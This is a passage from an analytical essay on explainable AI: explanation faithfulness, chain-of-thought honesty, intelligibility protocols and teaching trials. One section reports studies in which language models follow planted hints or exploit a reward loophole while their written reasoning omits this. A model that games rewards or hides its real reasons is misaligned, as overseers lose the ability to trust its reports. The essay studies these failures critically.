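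Selbæk and Hammer instead try to rebuild the model's predictions from the explanation. They turn each explanation into one curve per feature and add up the curves' values for each new case. They then compare these totals with the model's own predictions using R², which is 1 if the rebuilt predictions match the model's exactly and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the model's average prediction.

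Suppose the model assigns four applicants risks of 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, and the explanation yields 15, 15, 35 and 35. Each figure is off by 5 points, so the squared errors add up to 100. Guessing the average, 25, for every applicant would give squared errors of 225, 25, 25 and 225, which add up to 500. R² is therefore 1 − 100/500, or 0.8.

Across 13 real datasets, SHAP averaged 0.80 and LIME 0.54. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled SHAP's curves so that the effects no longer matched their feature values, its score fell to −0.42, as it should. LIME's score rose to 0.76 when they rescaled its curves, which suggests that the curves contained much of the right information but understated the size of the effects.

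Selbæk and Hammer think their results count somewhat against Rudin's view. SHAP's curves scored 0.895 when used to predict the actual outcomes, close to the additive model's 0.900. A bank could therefore keep its more accurate black box and learn nearly as much from the explanation as from a readable model. But the opaque models scored 0.917, and Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining difference to interactions between features. Explanations of this kind cannot express those interactions, so they leave out what makes the opaque models more accurate than a readable one. A good average score also does not show that the explanation of a particular refusal is right.

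Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple check for heat maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys what it has learned, to see whether the maps would change. Some kinds of map changed, but others, including those made by guided backpropagation, looked almost the same. Those maps must have depended mostly on the picture itself, such as its edges.

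The tests can be faulty too. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations and checked whether six quality measures gave the damaged versions worse scores. One established measure, called infidelity, gave the intact explanation a better score than the shuffled one only 35 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. Two measures that give better scores to explanations concentrated on a few features usually scored the damaged versions as better. A vendor could quote a good score on one of these measures for an explanation that was plainly wrong.

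### What language models leave out of their reasoning

To test whether a chain of thought records how the model reached its answer, researchers plant a hint in the question, see whether it changes the answer, and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they rearranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for the new question and wrote reasoning to support it. Such manipulations lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 tasks. Of 426 explanations that supported the biased answer, only one mentioned the bias.

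Reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, disclose more but not reliably. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked two of them each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned rewards for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit it in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

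METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported a more encouraging result later in 2025. When a clue was so complicated that the model had to work through it in words, the chain of thought almost always showed that the model had used it. A long calculation is harder to leave out of the chain of thought than a simple hint, which can change an answer without being mentioned. This is only partly reassuring for a loan officer, because an applicant's postcode is more like the simple hint. Developers have also released many newer models since these tests, so a bank would have to repeat the tests on the model it uses.

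Researchers can also look for an explanation in the network's internal parts instead of the model's words. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its answer described the standard school method of carrying the one. The researchers checked their account by altering internal features and observing the effect on the output. They did not test it with decision-makers such as doctors or loan officers, who would need a much simpler version.

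### Reasons in place of mechanisms

People's explanations of their own decisions might also fail a strict test of faithfulness. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) argues that machines should not usually have to meet a higher standard. When a council limits the height of new buildings, residents want to know what the council believed and wanted, such as its belief that the limit was necessary to protect local parks, rather than what happened in the councillors' brains. Zerilli holds that this kind of explanation is often enough for judging a machine's decision too, if it is brief and lets people predict what the machine will do with other inputs. For example, one network told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Explaining that it treated snow as a sign of a wolf leaves out its layers and weights, but is enough for people to see that the reason is a bad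 one.

Zerilli is closer to Rudin than this suggests. An explanation that lets people predict the machine has to be true to its behaviour, and the planted hints test whether it is. Someone who reads a chain of thought that omits the hint would wrongly expect the same answer without the hint. Zerilli also assumed that the systems were too simple to have deceptive motives. This was reasonable for the networks under discussion, but it is harder to assume of a model that exploits a loophole and writes a justification that never mentions the loophole. Zerilli allows that people sometimes need a deeper explanation, such as when they have to repair a malfunction or make sense of a puzzling correlation like the one between asthma and survival.

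The two do disagree about the program that predicts arrests. Zerilli grants that an explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading if the program used only age and criminal history, but he considers the explanation valuable if it predicts the program's scores accurately. A researcher studying the program's effects might agree, but a prisoner who relied on that explanation in an appeal would be challenging something the program did not do.

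Zhou and Danks think that whether an explanation must describe the machine's inner process depends on what the person is trying to do. Engineers need to know the process because they have to change it. People affected by a decision can at most change the inputs, so they need to know how different inputs would have changed the output. An explanation can describe this accurately without matching the internal steps. For example, x² − y² and (x + y)(x − y) always give the same number, though a computer would calculate them differently.

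A bolder reply is that an explanation need not even match the machine's behaviour if the user can check its claims, but such a check cannot reveal what the explanation omits. If a program reports a fracture and marks the spot, a radiologist can look at the bone, and it hardly matters what led the program to report it. On this argument, an unfaithful explanation is harmless because the check would expose any false claim. A loan officer, though, may confirm every fact in an explanation and never learn that the postcode tipped the decision.

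### Judging this answer and predicting the next one

The radiologist needs to judge whether this answer is right. A hospital deciding whether to use the program with a new scanner needs to predict how it will behave on unseen images. A true statement about the fracture helps the radiologist, whatever produced it, but may mislead the hospital. Rudin cites a network that responded to the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of equipment, not the state of the patient's lungs. A radiologist could have confirmed many of its correct diagnoses without learning that it might fail on images from another machine.

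An experiment could test the two needs separately. Researchers would give some decision-makers faithful explanations and others unfaithful ones that were equally plausible and easy to check. They would count how often each group followed the machine when it was right and overrode it when it was wrong. If the groups did equally well, people would not need faithfulness to judge single answers. The researchers would also ask both groups to predict the machine's answers to altered cases, such as the same applicant with a different postcode. Rudin and Zerilli should both expect the group with unfaithful explanations to do worse at this. If it did not, the main practical reason for demanding faithfulness would be gone, though a rejected applicant could still object to being given a false reason.

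## The view that understanding shows when a person can confirm or refute the machine

A faithful explanation, such as a printout of a model's 4,000 terms, may not help a loan officer judge the model's answer. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore look at what the person does with an explanation. They hold that only someone who has understood it can react in certain ways, so an observer who sees one of these reactions may infer that the explanation was intelligible to that person.

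### Three signs of understanding

In 2022 they proposed refutation and improved performance as signs of understanding. Baskar and colleagues, a group that includes the same three authors, later added confirmation. Their axioms for machine-to-human intelligibility are:

- Confirmation: if a person ratifies the machine's explanation, the explanation is intelligible to that person.
- Refutation: if a person refutes the machine's explanation, the explanation is intelligible to that person.
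- Performance: if the machine's explanation improves a person's performance, the explanation is intelligible to that person.

Three matching axioms cover what a person tells the machine. For example, chemists' knowledge of molecular structure improved one kind of neural network's predictions on 71 of 73 datasets, so under the performance axiom, that knowledge was intelligible to the network in those 71 cases.

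Each axiom gives a sufficient but not necessary condition for intelligibility. A radiologist may understand an explanation perfectly and move on to the next patient without comment. None of the axioms then applies, so we cannot use them to tell whether the explanation was intelligible. Baskar and colleagues therefore call the axioms a partial specification.

Srinivasan and colleagues raise the objection that their refutation axiom seems circular, since a person can hardly refute an explanation without first understanding it. They reply that the inference works for this very reason, because if refuting an explanation requires understanding it, anyone who refutes it must have understood it. The axiom would be circular as a definition of intelligibility, but it is only a rule for detecting intelligibility from behaviour.

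The reply meets the charge as stated, but an observer must still be able to recognise a refutation without already knowing whether the person understood. Srinivasan and colleagues require only that the decision-maker classify the explanation as incomplete or incorrect, and a loan officer who does not understand the printout can still tick a box marked "incorrect". If a refutation has to be a reasoned judgement, the observer must examine the person's reasons.

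When they discuss how people and machines might collaborate, they suggest that a person's reason for refuting an explanation could take the form of a counterexample. Suppose a bank's model recommends refusing an applicant because the applicant changed jobs twice in a year. The loan officer could show that this reason is too general by pointing to a borrower who also changed jobs twice and repaid in full, or that it is too specific by pointing to someone who changed jobs only once and was an equally bad risk. It would be hard to produce either counterexample without understanding the explanation.

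### Ratify, refute, revise or reject

Baskar and colleagues built these ideas into a communication protocol called PXP, for "predict and explain". The protocol treats the person and the machine alike. Each has an answer to the case and an explanation for it, and each can tell whether two answers match and whether two explanations agree. One side opens a session by sending its answer and explanation. The other side compares them with its own, then replies with its current answer, its current explanation and one of four tags:

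| | Explanations agree | Explanations disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Answers match | Ratify | Revise or refute |
| Answers differ | Revise or refute | Reject |

Where the table allows two tags, the receiver first tries to learn from the message. If the receiver's new answer and explanation both fit the sender's, the tag is "revise"; otherwise it is "refute". The two sides take turns until one ends the session, and a cap on repeated messages guarantees that it will end.

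Suppose the bank's machine recommends refusing a loan because of the applicant's debts. A loan officer who would have refused for the same reason sends "ratify". An officer who would have refused because of the applicant's unstable employment agrees with the recommendation but not the explanation. This officer looks at the debts again and sends "revise" if they now seem the better reason, or "refute" if they do not. An officer who would have approved the loan, and who thinks the debts are small, sends "reject".

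A session is one-way intelligible for the person if the person's messages include at least one "ratify" or "revise" and no "reject". It is one-way intelligible for the machine if the machine's messages meet the same condition, and two-way intelligible if both sides' messages do. By this definition, the session was not intelligible for the officer who sent "reject", even though the officer may have fully understood the machine's reasoning and thought all of it wrong.

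Baskar and colleagues illustrate the definitions with imaginary machines. The lucky machine gives the right answer by chance and supports it with gibberish. If the person refutes the gibberish, supplies a correct explanation and ends the session, the session is intelligible for neither side. If the machine instead keeps revising its explanation into new gibberish, the session becomes one-way intelligible for the machine, because it has sent "revise", but never for the person, even if the machine's answers are always correct. The helpful machine offers an explanation that leads the person to revise, and then ratifies the person's new view. This session is two-way intelligible, and they describe it as the machine teaching the person.

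The protocol works smoothly only if both sides apply the same standards for when answers match and explanations agree. A program can compare explanations written in formal logic. For explanations in ordinary language, Baskar and colleagues expect that developers will need to do more work and may have to train a separate model to judge whether they agree.

### Thirty chest X-rays

Both groups apply their ideas to the X-ray tool whose explanation a senior radiologist faulted for leaving out an opacification. The original study is by Khincha, Krishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing and Evaluating an Explainable Model for COVID-19 Diagnosis from Chest X-rays*. Their program used neural networks to look for features such as clouding in the lungs, and a decision tree then used these features to decide whether the patient had Covid. The written explanation listed the tests along the branch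 that the tree had followed. The program was right about 97.3 per cent of 328 test images, although it missed 7 of the 30 Covid cases. (Srinivasan and colleagues mention a claimed accuracy of over 99 per cent, which is too high.)

A radiologist from the British National Health Service diagnosed 30 of the images, saw the program's diagnosis of each, and then rated the explanations. Of the written ones, the radiologist found 17 useful, one somewhat useful and 12 not useful. Khincha and colleagues did not ask whether the radiologist understood them. The two later papers classify the written explanations by whether the radiologist judged them sufficient, incomplete or incorrect, and by what the radiologist thought of the program's answer:

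| Explanation | Answer correct | Answer wrong | Unsure about answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Incomplete | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Srinivasan and colleagues count the 13 incomplete or incorrect explanations as refuted and infer that the radiologist found them intelligible. They draw no conclusion about the other 17. Baskar and colleagues use the same figures but tag the 17 as ratified. They tag 11 of the remaining 13 as refuted and two as rejected, because the radiologist thought both the answer and the explanation were wrong in those two cases and gave no clarification. Only the 17 ratified cases meet their definition of one-way intelligibility, so the two papers treat opposite sets of cases as intelligible.

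Baskar and colleagues explain the change in a footnote. Suppose one side offers a mathematical proof, and the other refutes it and ends the session. The tag does not show whether the second side found a bad step or could not follow the proof, so they do not let refutations alone establish intelligibility. Readers can easily miss this. In *Beyond Message Passing*, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) survey 18 protocols for communication between AI agents and rate PXP among the few that explicitly support clarifying and verifying meaning. They take "refute" to mean that the receiver understands the reasoning but finds it wrong or insufficient, which is more than the tag can establish.

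The later paper keeps the refutation axiom and is formally consistent with the earlier paper. Baskar and colleagues prove that any session the protocol classes as intelligible for the person also satisfies one of the axioms, but they do not prove the converse. An explanation can therefore be intelligible under the axioms and still fail the protocol's test.

The protocol's caution makes sense for someone who can see only the tags, but here it discards good evidence. The radiologist added a clarification to all 11 refuted explanations, as with the missing opacification, so these refutations are at least as good a sign of understanding as the 17 approvals.

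Approvals are ambiguous too, because a person can "ratify" an explanation after examining it or merely because they like the answer. The radiologist approved 17 explanations, all for answers the radiologist thought correct, and none of the nine explanations for answers that seemed wrong or doubtful. A careful reader of explanations might produce this pattern, but so might someone who judged each explanation by its conclusion. The best evidence that the radiologist assessed the explanations separately from the answers is that, in four cases, the radiologist accepted the answer but found fault with the reasons for it.

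The line between refuting and rejecting also seems unsettled. Under the protocol's table, a person who disagrees with both the answer and the explanation should reject. The radiologist disagreed with both in five cases, yet Baskar and colleagues tag three of them as refuted because the explanation was incomplete rather than incorrect. In another four cases the radiologist was unsure about the answer, which the table doesn't cover. Settling these points would not change the total of 17.

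A more serious problem is that the program could not respond to objections. If it had corrected its explanation of the opacification and the radiologist had approved the correction, the protocol would have counted the session as intelligible. The verdict therefore depends partly on what the machine can do after the person objects.

### PEIRS and its users' objections

PEIRS, a program from the early 1990s, wrote comments on laboratory results such as thyroid tests and blood gases, and explained each comment by listing the rules that had led to it. A pathologist read the comment and the rules and, if something was wrong, corrected the program by adding a rule where its reasoning had failed.

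Suppose PEIRS treats a high level of thyroid-stimulating hormone as a sign of an underactive thyroid. The pathologist notices that one patient already takes thyroid hormone and adds an exception for such patients, with the comment that the dose may be too low. The old rule still applies to everyone else.

Baskar and colleagues report that PEIRS grew from about 200 rules to 950 in about 120 working days, or roughly six a day. A pathologist with no programming experience added all the new rules by correcting the program's output. PEIRS interpreted about 500 reports a day, and in about 92 per cent of cases both the comment and the reasoning behind it were right. Other laboratory systems have used the same method on a larger scale. One had about 3,000 rules by 2013 and remained in use until October 2022, interpreting about 8,000 reports a day.

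In the protocol's terms, each correction at PEIRS was a two-way intelligible session because the machine opened, the pathologist refuted, the machine revised and the pathologist ratified. Srinivasan and colleagues stress the revision because people soon lose patience with a machine that makes the same mistake on the same kind of data. The X-ray program would have repeated its mistakes, since its developers built its model once and left it unchanged.

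PEIRS is strong evidence that experts will keep correcting a machine when their corrections take effect, but weaker evidence about whether people can understand what a machine has learned. PEIRS could not form hypotheses from data, and most of the rules the pathologist read were ones the pathologist had written. The last step of each session adds little evidence, because the program had to accept every correction.

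Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. PEIRS could suggest only what its users already knew, so it could improve their performance only by helping to manage fatigue. Its developers fixed its basic vocabulary at the start. If two cases needed different comments but had identical descriptions in that vocabulary, the pathologist could see the mistake but be unable to write a rule to correct it. Above all, the method assumes that the person can always refute the machine correctly.

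### Tests with a language model

Language models can take part in such exchanges without anyone writing rules. Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*, tested PXP with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two tasks. In one, the model diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, four for each of five conditions, and wrote a report on each. In the other, it proposed and explained a way to synthesise each of 20 small molecules. A session could have up to ten messages.

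Chemists, including at least one of the paper's authors, assessed the synthesis plans. No radiologists were available, so the X-ray sessions used a database of expert diagnoses and reports in place of a person. A second language model judged whether the machine's report was consistent with the one in the database.

In the X-ray task, a median of 19 of the 20 sessions across five runs were one-way intelligible for the "person". In three runs of the chemistry task, the counts were 17, 18 and 19. Almost every session was also intelligible for the machine. In one chemistry run, the chemist and the model agreed within three messages on 8 of the 20 molecules, and agreed on another seven after some refutation and revision. Those seven are the most encouraging result because they suggest the model could act on a chemist's objections stated in ordinary language.

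The high totals are weaker evidence of intelligibility than they look, because nobody read the X-ray reports. "Intelligible for the person" means only that one language model rated another's report as consistent with a stored text. Mestha and colleagues also barred both sides from sending "reject" early in a session. A single complete disagreement, which would have disqualified the session under the original rules, instead counted as a refutation or revision, and the session could still qualify if the two sides agreed later.

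Mestha and colleagues also graded the sessions using Michie's terms. They called a session strongly intelligible for the person if the person only ratified or revised, and ultra-strongly intelligible if at least one of those messages was a revision. Between 4 and 12 of the 20 sessions in each run were strong for the person. In all of them the person had approved the machine's first message, which Mestha and colleagues call a degenerate form of strong intelligibility. No session in any run was ultra-strong for the person, including those with the chemists. The database could not have produced an ultra-strong session because its contents never changed.

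Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and a more accurate one would probably get immediate approval more often. This would raise the share of intelligible sessions, but mostly through quick approvals, which are the weakest evidence of understanding.

### When agreement is not a good sign

A person can approve an explanation with one click, without reading it. Srinivasan and colleagues mention evidence that specialists sometimes fail to override a machine's errors, and later experiments have measured how often people accept wrong answers without question. Approval would be better evidence of understanding if the person had also shown that they were willing to withhold it. A hospital could test this by mixing a few explanations it knows to be wrong into a radiologist's cases. A radiologist who approved 17 sound explanations and refuted three planted ones would have shown an ability to tell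 them apart, which 20 straight approvals could not show.

Revision raises a different problem, in the proof that connects the protocol to the axioms. Baskar and colleagues consider a session that is one-way intelligible for the person, so the person must have sent "ratify" or "revise". If the person ratified, the confirmation axiom applies. If the person revised, then the person at first disagreed with the machine's answer or its explanation and now agrees with both. Baskar and colleagues want to apply the performance axiom here, which requires that the person's performance has improved. They assume that a person who comes to agree with the machine has improved by doing so.

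This is false whenever the machine is wrong. Suppose a radiologist and a program agree about what is visible in an X-ray, but the radiologist concludes that the patient has Covid and the program concludes the opposite. The radiologist is right but defers to the program and sends "revise", and the program replies "ratify". The tags are the same as those of the helpful machine, so the session counts as two-way intelligible. But the radiologist's performance has worsened, and the patient may go untreated.

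Revising a decision, like approving one, may not show understanding, because people also defer to machines whose reasons they have not followed. A defender could give up the claim about performance and still argue that revising shows understanding, since an explanation cannot persuade someone who does not understand it. That is often true, and a person can understand a bad argument and still be persuaded by it, but not everyone who revises has been persuaded by the explanation.

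In the X-ray task, Mestha and colleagues let the model revise its answer only if the change improved its accuracy on a separate set of cases. They dropped this check when the model worked with chemists, and found that the machine's side of a session could then count as intelligible even if the machine's performance had not improved.

Baskar and colleagues bring the truth into their model through an "oracle", a source of answers that are always right, such as an experiment might provide. They prove that if either side has the oracle's answer to a case and the two sides reach agreement, both will end up with an answer that matches the oracle's. A radiologist who must decide this afternoon usually has no such source, because the test result that would settle the matter arrives later or never. Baskar and colleagues also accept that the order of the tags alone can show only a limited amount about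 intelligibility.

The performance axiom depends least on what people say about an explanation, provided someone measures their performance against known answers, but it is also the hardest to apply. A doctor may improve through practice or for some other reason, and Srinivasan and colleagues warn that researchers must take care to show that the explanation was responsible. Khincha and colleagues collected one radiologist's opinions but did not measure whether the explanations improved the radiologist's diagnoses. Mestha and colleagues tracked the machine's performance but not the chemists', because they found it hard to set a baseline for specialists with different expertise.

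## The view that an explanation should teach the person something

A radiologist can approve or refute a program's explanation without getting better at reading X-rays. Michie's ultra-strong grade also requires people to learn more from the machine than they would from the examples alone. Researchers have tried several times to build a machine that meets this standard, with mixed results.

### Measuring what people have learned

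A trial needs two groups, because someone who has seen an explanation cannot go back to not having seen it. The researchers assign people to the groups at random. One group studies a set of examples with their answers, and the other studies what the machine has learned from those examples. The researchers then take all of this material away and test everyone on new cases. The result is the explanatory effect:

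explanatory effect = mean score with the explanation − mean score without it

Suppose a bank divides 40 trainee loan officers into two equal groups. For half an hour, one group studies old applications and their outcomes, and the other studies the machine's rules for telling good risks from bad. Everyone then judges the same ten new applications. If the group that studied the rules gets 7.5 right on average and the other gets 6, the explanatory effect is +1.5. If the group that studied the rules averages only 5, the effect is −1 and the explanation has done harm. With groups this small, either difference might be due to chance, so the bank would also need a statistical test.

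### A grandparent in disguise

Muggleton and colleagues reported the first successful demonstration in 2018. They modelled it on school reading tests, in which a child reads a passage and answers questions about it. They replaced the passage with a few lines of Prolog, a language for writing logical rules. A learning system called Metagol had derived the rules from a few positive and negative examples. The rules defined "grandparent", which the researchers disguised as invented chemistry so that nobody would recognise it.

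The participants were 43 cognitive science students who already knew Prolog. Twenty-two saw only the examples and tried to find the rules themselves. Thirteen wrote down an answer, and one was right. Without that student, the group averaged 1.76 out of 7 on the test. The same students then saw Metagol's rules and averaged 5.24 on a matching test. The other 21 students saw the rules without having searched for them and averaged 4.33. The fairest comparison is between the second group's score and the first group's score before it saw the rules, which gives an explanatory effect of 2.57 questions (4.33 − 1.76).

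This is a large effect, but it may exaggerate what the students learned. Five of the seven questions were yes-or-no, so guessing on those would have earned about 2.5 points. The students who had seen only the examples scored less than that, presumably because many of them gave no answer. In a companion experiment, the program was still on the page when the questions appeared. If the chemistry test had the same layout, the scores show only that the students could apply rules they had in front of them.

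### When an explanation makes people worse

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues first tried to teach people noughts and crosses. Three trials produced no consistent effect, and they suspected that the adults already played too well to improve much. So they disguised this task too, as the Island Game, which few people would recognise as noughts and crosses. Two players take turns to claim nine territories on three islands, and each territory corresponds to a square of the noughts-and-crosses board. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource.

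A program learned rules for winning from positions where the win was one, two or three moves away. With one move to go, the rule is to make the winning move. With two to go, the player should create two pairs at once and leave the opponent with none. (A pair is two of the three territories needed for a win, with the third still free.) The opponent can block only one of the pairs, so the player completes the other. With three to go, the player should create a single pair, which the opponent has to block, and choose it so that the two-pair move is available next.

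The main comparison was between two groups of 29 crowd workers who had neither excelled nor failed at a first test. Everyone practised on nine positions and learned which of two moves was correct in each. One group also saw text and pictures that explained why the right move worked and the wrong one failed. On the final test, this group did better than the other at positions two moves from a win (p = 0.028) and worse at positions three moves away (p = 0.005). The groups did not differ significantly at positions one move away. The explanations were all correct, so people can do worse with a correct explanation than with none.

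### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues explain these results with a "cognitive window", a version of Michie's human window that researchers can calculate. An explanation falls inside the window only if its set of rules is small enough for people to learn and applying the rules takes less effort than solving the problem without them. They conjecture that a set of rules too large to learn does harm, and that rules no easier to apply than a person's own method bring no benefit.

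To measure size, they treat learning as a search through all the sets of rules that someone could write. Suppose there are m templates for a rule. Each template has a conclusion and up to j conditions, and the learner fills each of these places with one of p basic ideas, such as "make a move" or "count the pairs". The number of possible sets of n rules is then at most

mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

In the Island Game, m is 4, j is 2 and p is 2, which gives 4 × 2³ = 32 possibilities for a single rule. Two rules give 32², or 1,024, and four give about a million. The strategy for winning in two moves takes two rules. The strategy for winning in three moves takes seven rules when written out in full, which gives about 34 billion possibilities.

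Ai and colleagues asked participants to describe their strategies in writing, and concluded from the answers that the crowd workers could manage about two rules and a group of students about four. The three-move strategy was too large for either group. People apparently learned only parts of it, and following part of a strategy can be worse than using one's own judgement.

To measure effort, they count the symbols that a person must keep in mind. A noughts-and-crosses position takes 10 symbols, one for the board and one for each square. Finding a legal move takes 34: 12 to pose the question, 21 to hold the old and new positions together, and 1 to register success. They add up the symbols for the machine's rules and compare the total with that of a basic method, which uses only the ability to make moves and recognise a win. The rule for winning in one move saves no effort, because it is the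 same as the basic method. The two-pair rule saves a good deal, because the player can count pairs instead of imagining every reply.

A short rule can still be hard to apply. In the companion experiment by Muggleton and colleagues, 54 of 78 students recognised a program for "great-grandparent", which takes up to eight rules, but only 32 recognised "ancestor", which takes four. The definition of "ancestor" refers to itself, so the reader has to apply it repeatedly.

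The window fits the Island Game results well, but perhaps partly because Ai and colleagues used the same experiment to estimate how many rules people could learn and to confirm the theory. Their limit of four rules for students comes from only 13 students. A fairer test would set the limit in advance and use it to predict which explanations will do harm in a new task.

### Sorting fruit

The next study did make one prediction in advance. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people to put fruit in order of weight using a balance that compared two pieces at a time. Participants combined two ordered rows in the merging task and ordered a jumbled row in the sorting task. Merging is useful for sorting because merge sort, an efficient method, repeatedly merges short ordered rows into longer ones.

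The analysis covered 79 crowd workers in four groups of about 20. Two groups learned merging first and two learned sorting first. One group in each pair saw explanations of merging that the researchers based on machine-learned rules. The score was a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfectly ordered row. People who learned merging first were better at sorting (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on either task.

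Ai and colleagues had predicted that the explanations would not improve merging, because the machine's rules were no easier to apply than the basic method. The result is consistent with the cognitive window but supports it only weakly, because groups of 20 are too small to distinguish an explanation that does nothing from one that helps a little.

Ai and colleagues found a more hopeful sign in how people sorted. Among the 20 who learned merging first and saw explanations, the number who at least once used something like quick sort, another efficient method, rose from 7 in training to 13 in the test. Those answers averaged 0.83, against 0.73 for the group's other answers. They infer that the explanations helped novices develop a better strategy. However, answers using the new strategy scored only about as well as those of the group that learned merging first without explanations, which averaged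 0.83 when not using merge sort and 0.87 when using it.

### Explanations written by language models

In all these experiments, people had to turn the machine's rules into teaching material by hand or find students who could read Prolog. In a 2025 trial, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues used language models to translate the rules instead. A learning system produced the rules, two models described the code in plain English, and a third combined their descriptions into an explanation. Three models then graded the results. People checked the best-rated explanations for mistakes and rejected some that ignored the structure of the problem.

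The lesson was how to find a fault with as few tests as possible. Participants saw an electrical circuit with one faulty gate and chose where to test first. The best test divides the suspect gates evenly. With eight suspect gates, a test that splits them four and four yields one bit of information, while a test that separates one gate from the other seven yields only 0.54 bits. After the lesson, participants answered five questions about circuits, five about blocked water pipes and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The same strategy works for all three kinds of question.

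Of the 144 people whose results the researchers analysed, 40 studied alone, 62 received explanations written by language models, and 42 received short explanations written by experts. The three groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). Among the 56 people who had done well on their first question, the expert explanations led to better results on circuits than either self-study or the models' explanations. This result is worth following up, but the researchers found it by dividing the participants after the main comparison had shown no significant differences.

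The models acting as judges had rated the generated explanations as more accessible and more educational than the handmade ones from the game and sorting studies. Muggleton and colleagues conclude that such ratings do not predict what people learn. They suspect that the generated explanations were too long, which the grading criteria did not penalise. The evidence is slightly less direct than this suggests, because nobody tested whether people would learn the Island Game or sorting better from the generated explanations. But a high rating from the judges clearly did not guarantee any teaching benefit. The models in the trial are now old, and newer ones may write better lessons, but only another trial with people could confirm that.

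Models may be more useful if they take the learner's place. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave models explanations and then tested the models as researchers would test people. One of the human studies they tried to reproduce taught people to predict blood alcohol levels. Those who learned from counterfactual explanations got 63.6 per cent of new cases right, against 61.4 per cent with causal explanations and 59.0 per cent in a control group. Across this and four other uses of explanation, the models' rankings of the alternatives tended to agree with people's. A developer could use this method to discard poor explanations before paying for a human trial, though Kenny and colleagues do not propose it as a replacement for one.

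### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

The experiments so far taught beginners things that some people already knew. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach the world's best chess players something that perhaps nobody knew, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human.

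They looked for concepts in AlphaZero's internal activity. For a given position, they compared AlphaZero's preferred line of play with lines it had considered and rated lower. They then searched for the simplest pattern of activity that was at least as strong at every step of the preferred line as in the others. To see whether a pattern was worth teaching, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified it and tested that version on new ones. They also discarded patterns that human grandmasters' games could account for as well as AlphaZero's own games could.

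In one position, a grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the black king's defences just enough for a later queen sacrifice to work.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no description of the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

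| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But the gains and losses vary so much that the standard error must be at least 0.3, which makes the result less certain than reported.

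Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept, which seems right, because it had no comparison group and so did not measure the effect of the explanations. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may just have learned to expect strange moves. When the learner was a program, Schut and colleagues did include a comparison, and training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less than training on a concept. World champions are hard to recruit, but a second group of grandmasters could have studied random positions.

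Even so, these players learned more than the two masters who faced Thompson's table in Toronto. Nobody had picked out positions in the table that shared an idea, as Schut and colleagues did for AlphaZero. Well-chosen examples may teach an expert something that no one has yet put into words.

### What it is worth to pass the test

This is the hardest standard for an explanation to meet by persuasion alone. A loan officer may find an explanation convincing, approve of it and change a decision because of it, but none of this will help the officer judge new applications without the explanation. Testing the officer on such applications can also show that an explanation does harm, which people's opinions of it might never reveal.

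A test of what people learn from an explanation is only as good as its answer key. If a hospital taught doctors the old pneumonia model's rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, then scored them against the same hospital's records, their scores would probably improve even though they had learned something dangerous. The grandmasters' test had a milder version of this problem, since they earned points for agreeing with AlphaZero whether or not it had found the best move.

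These trials also did not show whether people who have learned from a machine are better at noticing its mistakes, because the researchers either taught correct rules or removed the faulty explanations before the lesson. Michie's two supervisors would have needed to recognise a malfunction. A good lesson might have helped them do so, or made them trust the system too much.

The standard is also slow to apply. A trial takes dozens of people and a supply of cases with known answers, and it yields only a group average, so it cannot show whether a particular doctor has understood a particular explanation. The standard may also rule out explanations that are useful only once. If a program marks a hairline fracture that a doctor had overlooked, the mark may lead to the right treatment without teaching the doctor anything that would help with the next patient.

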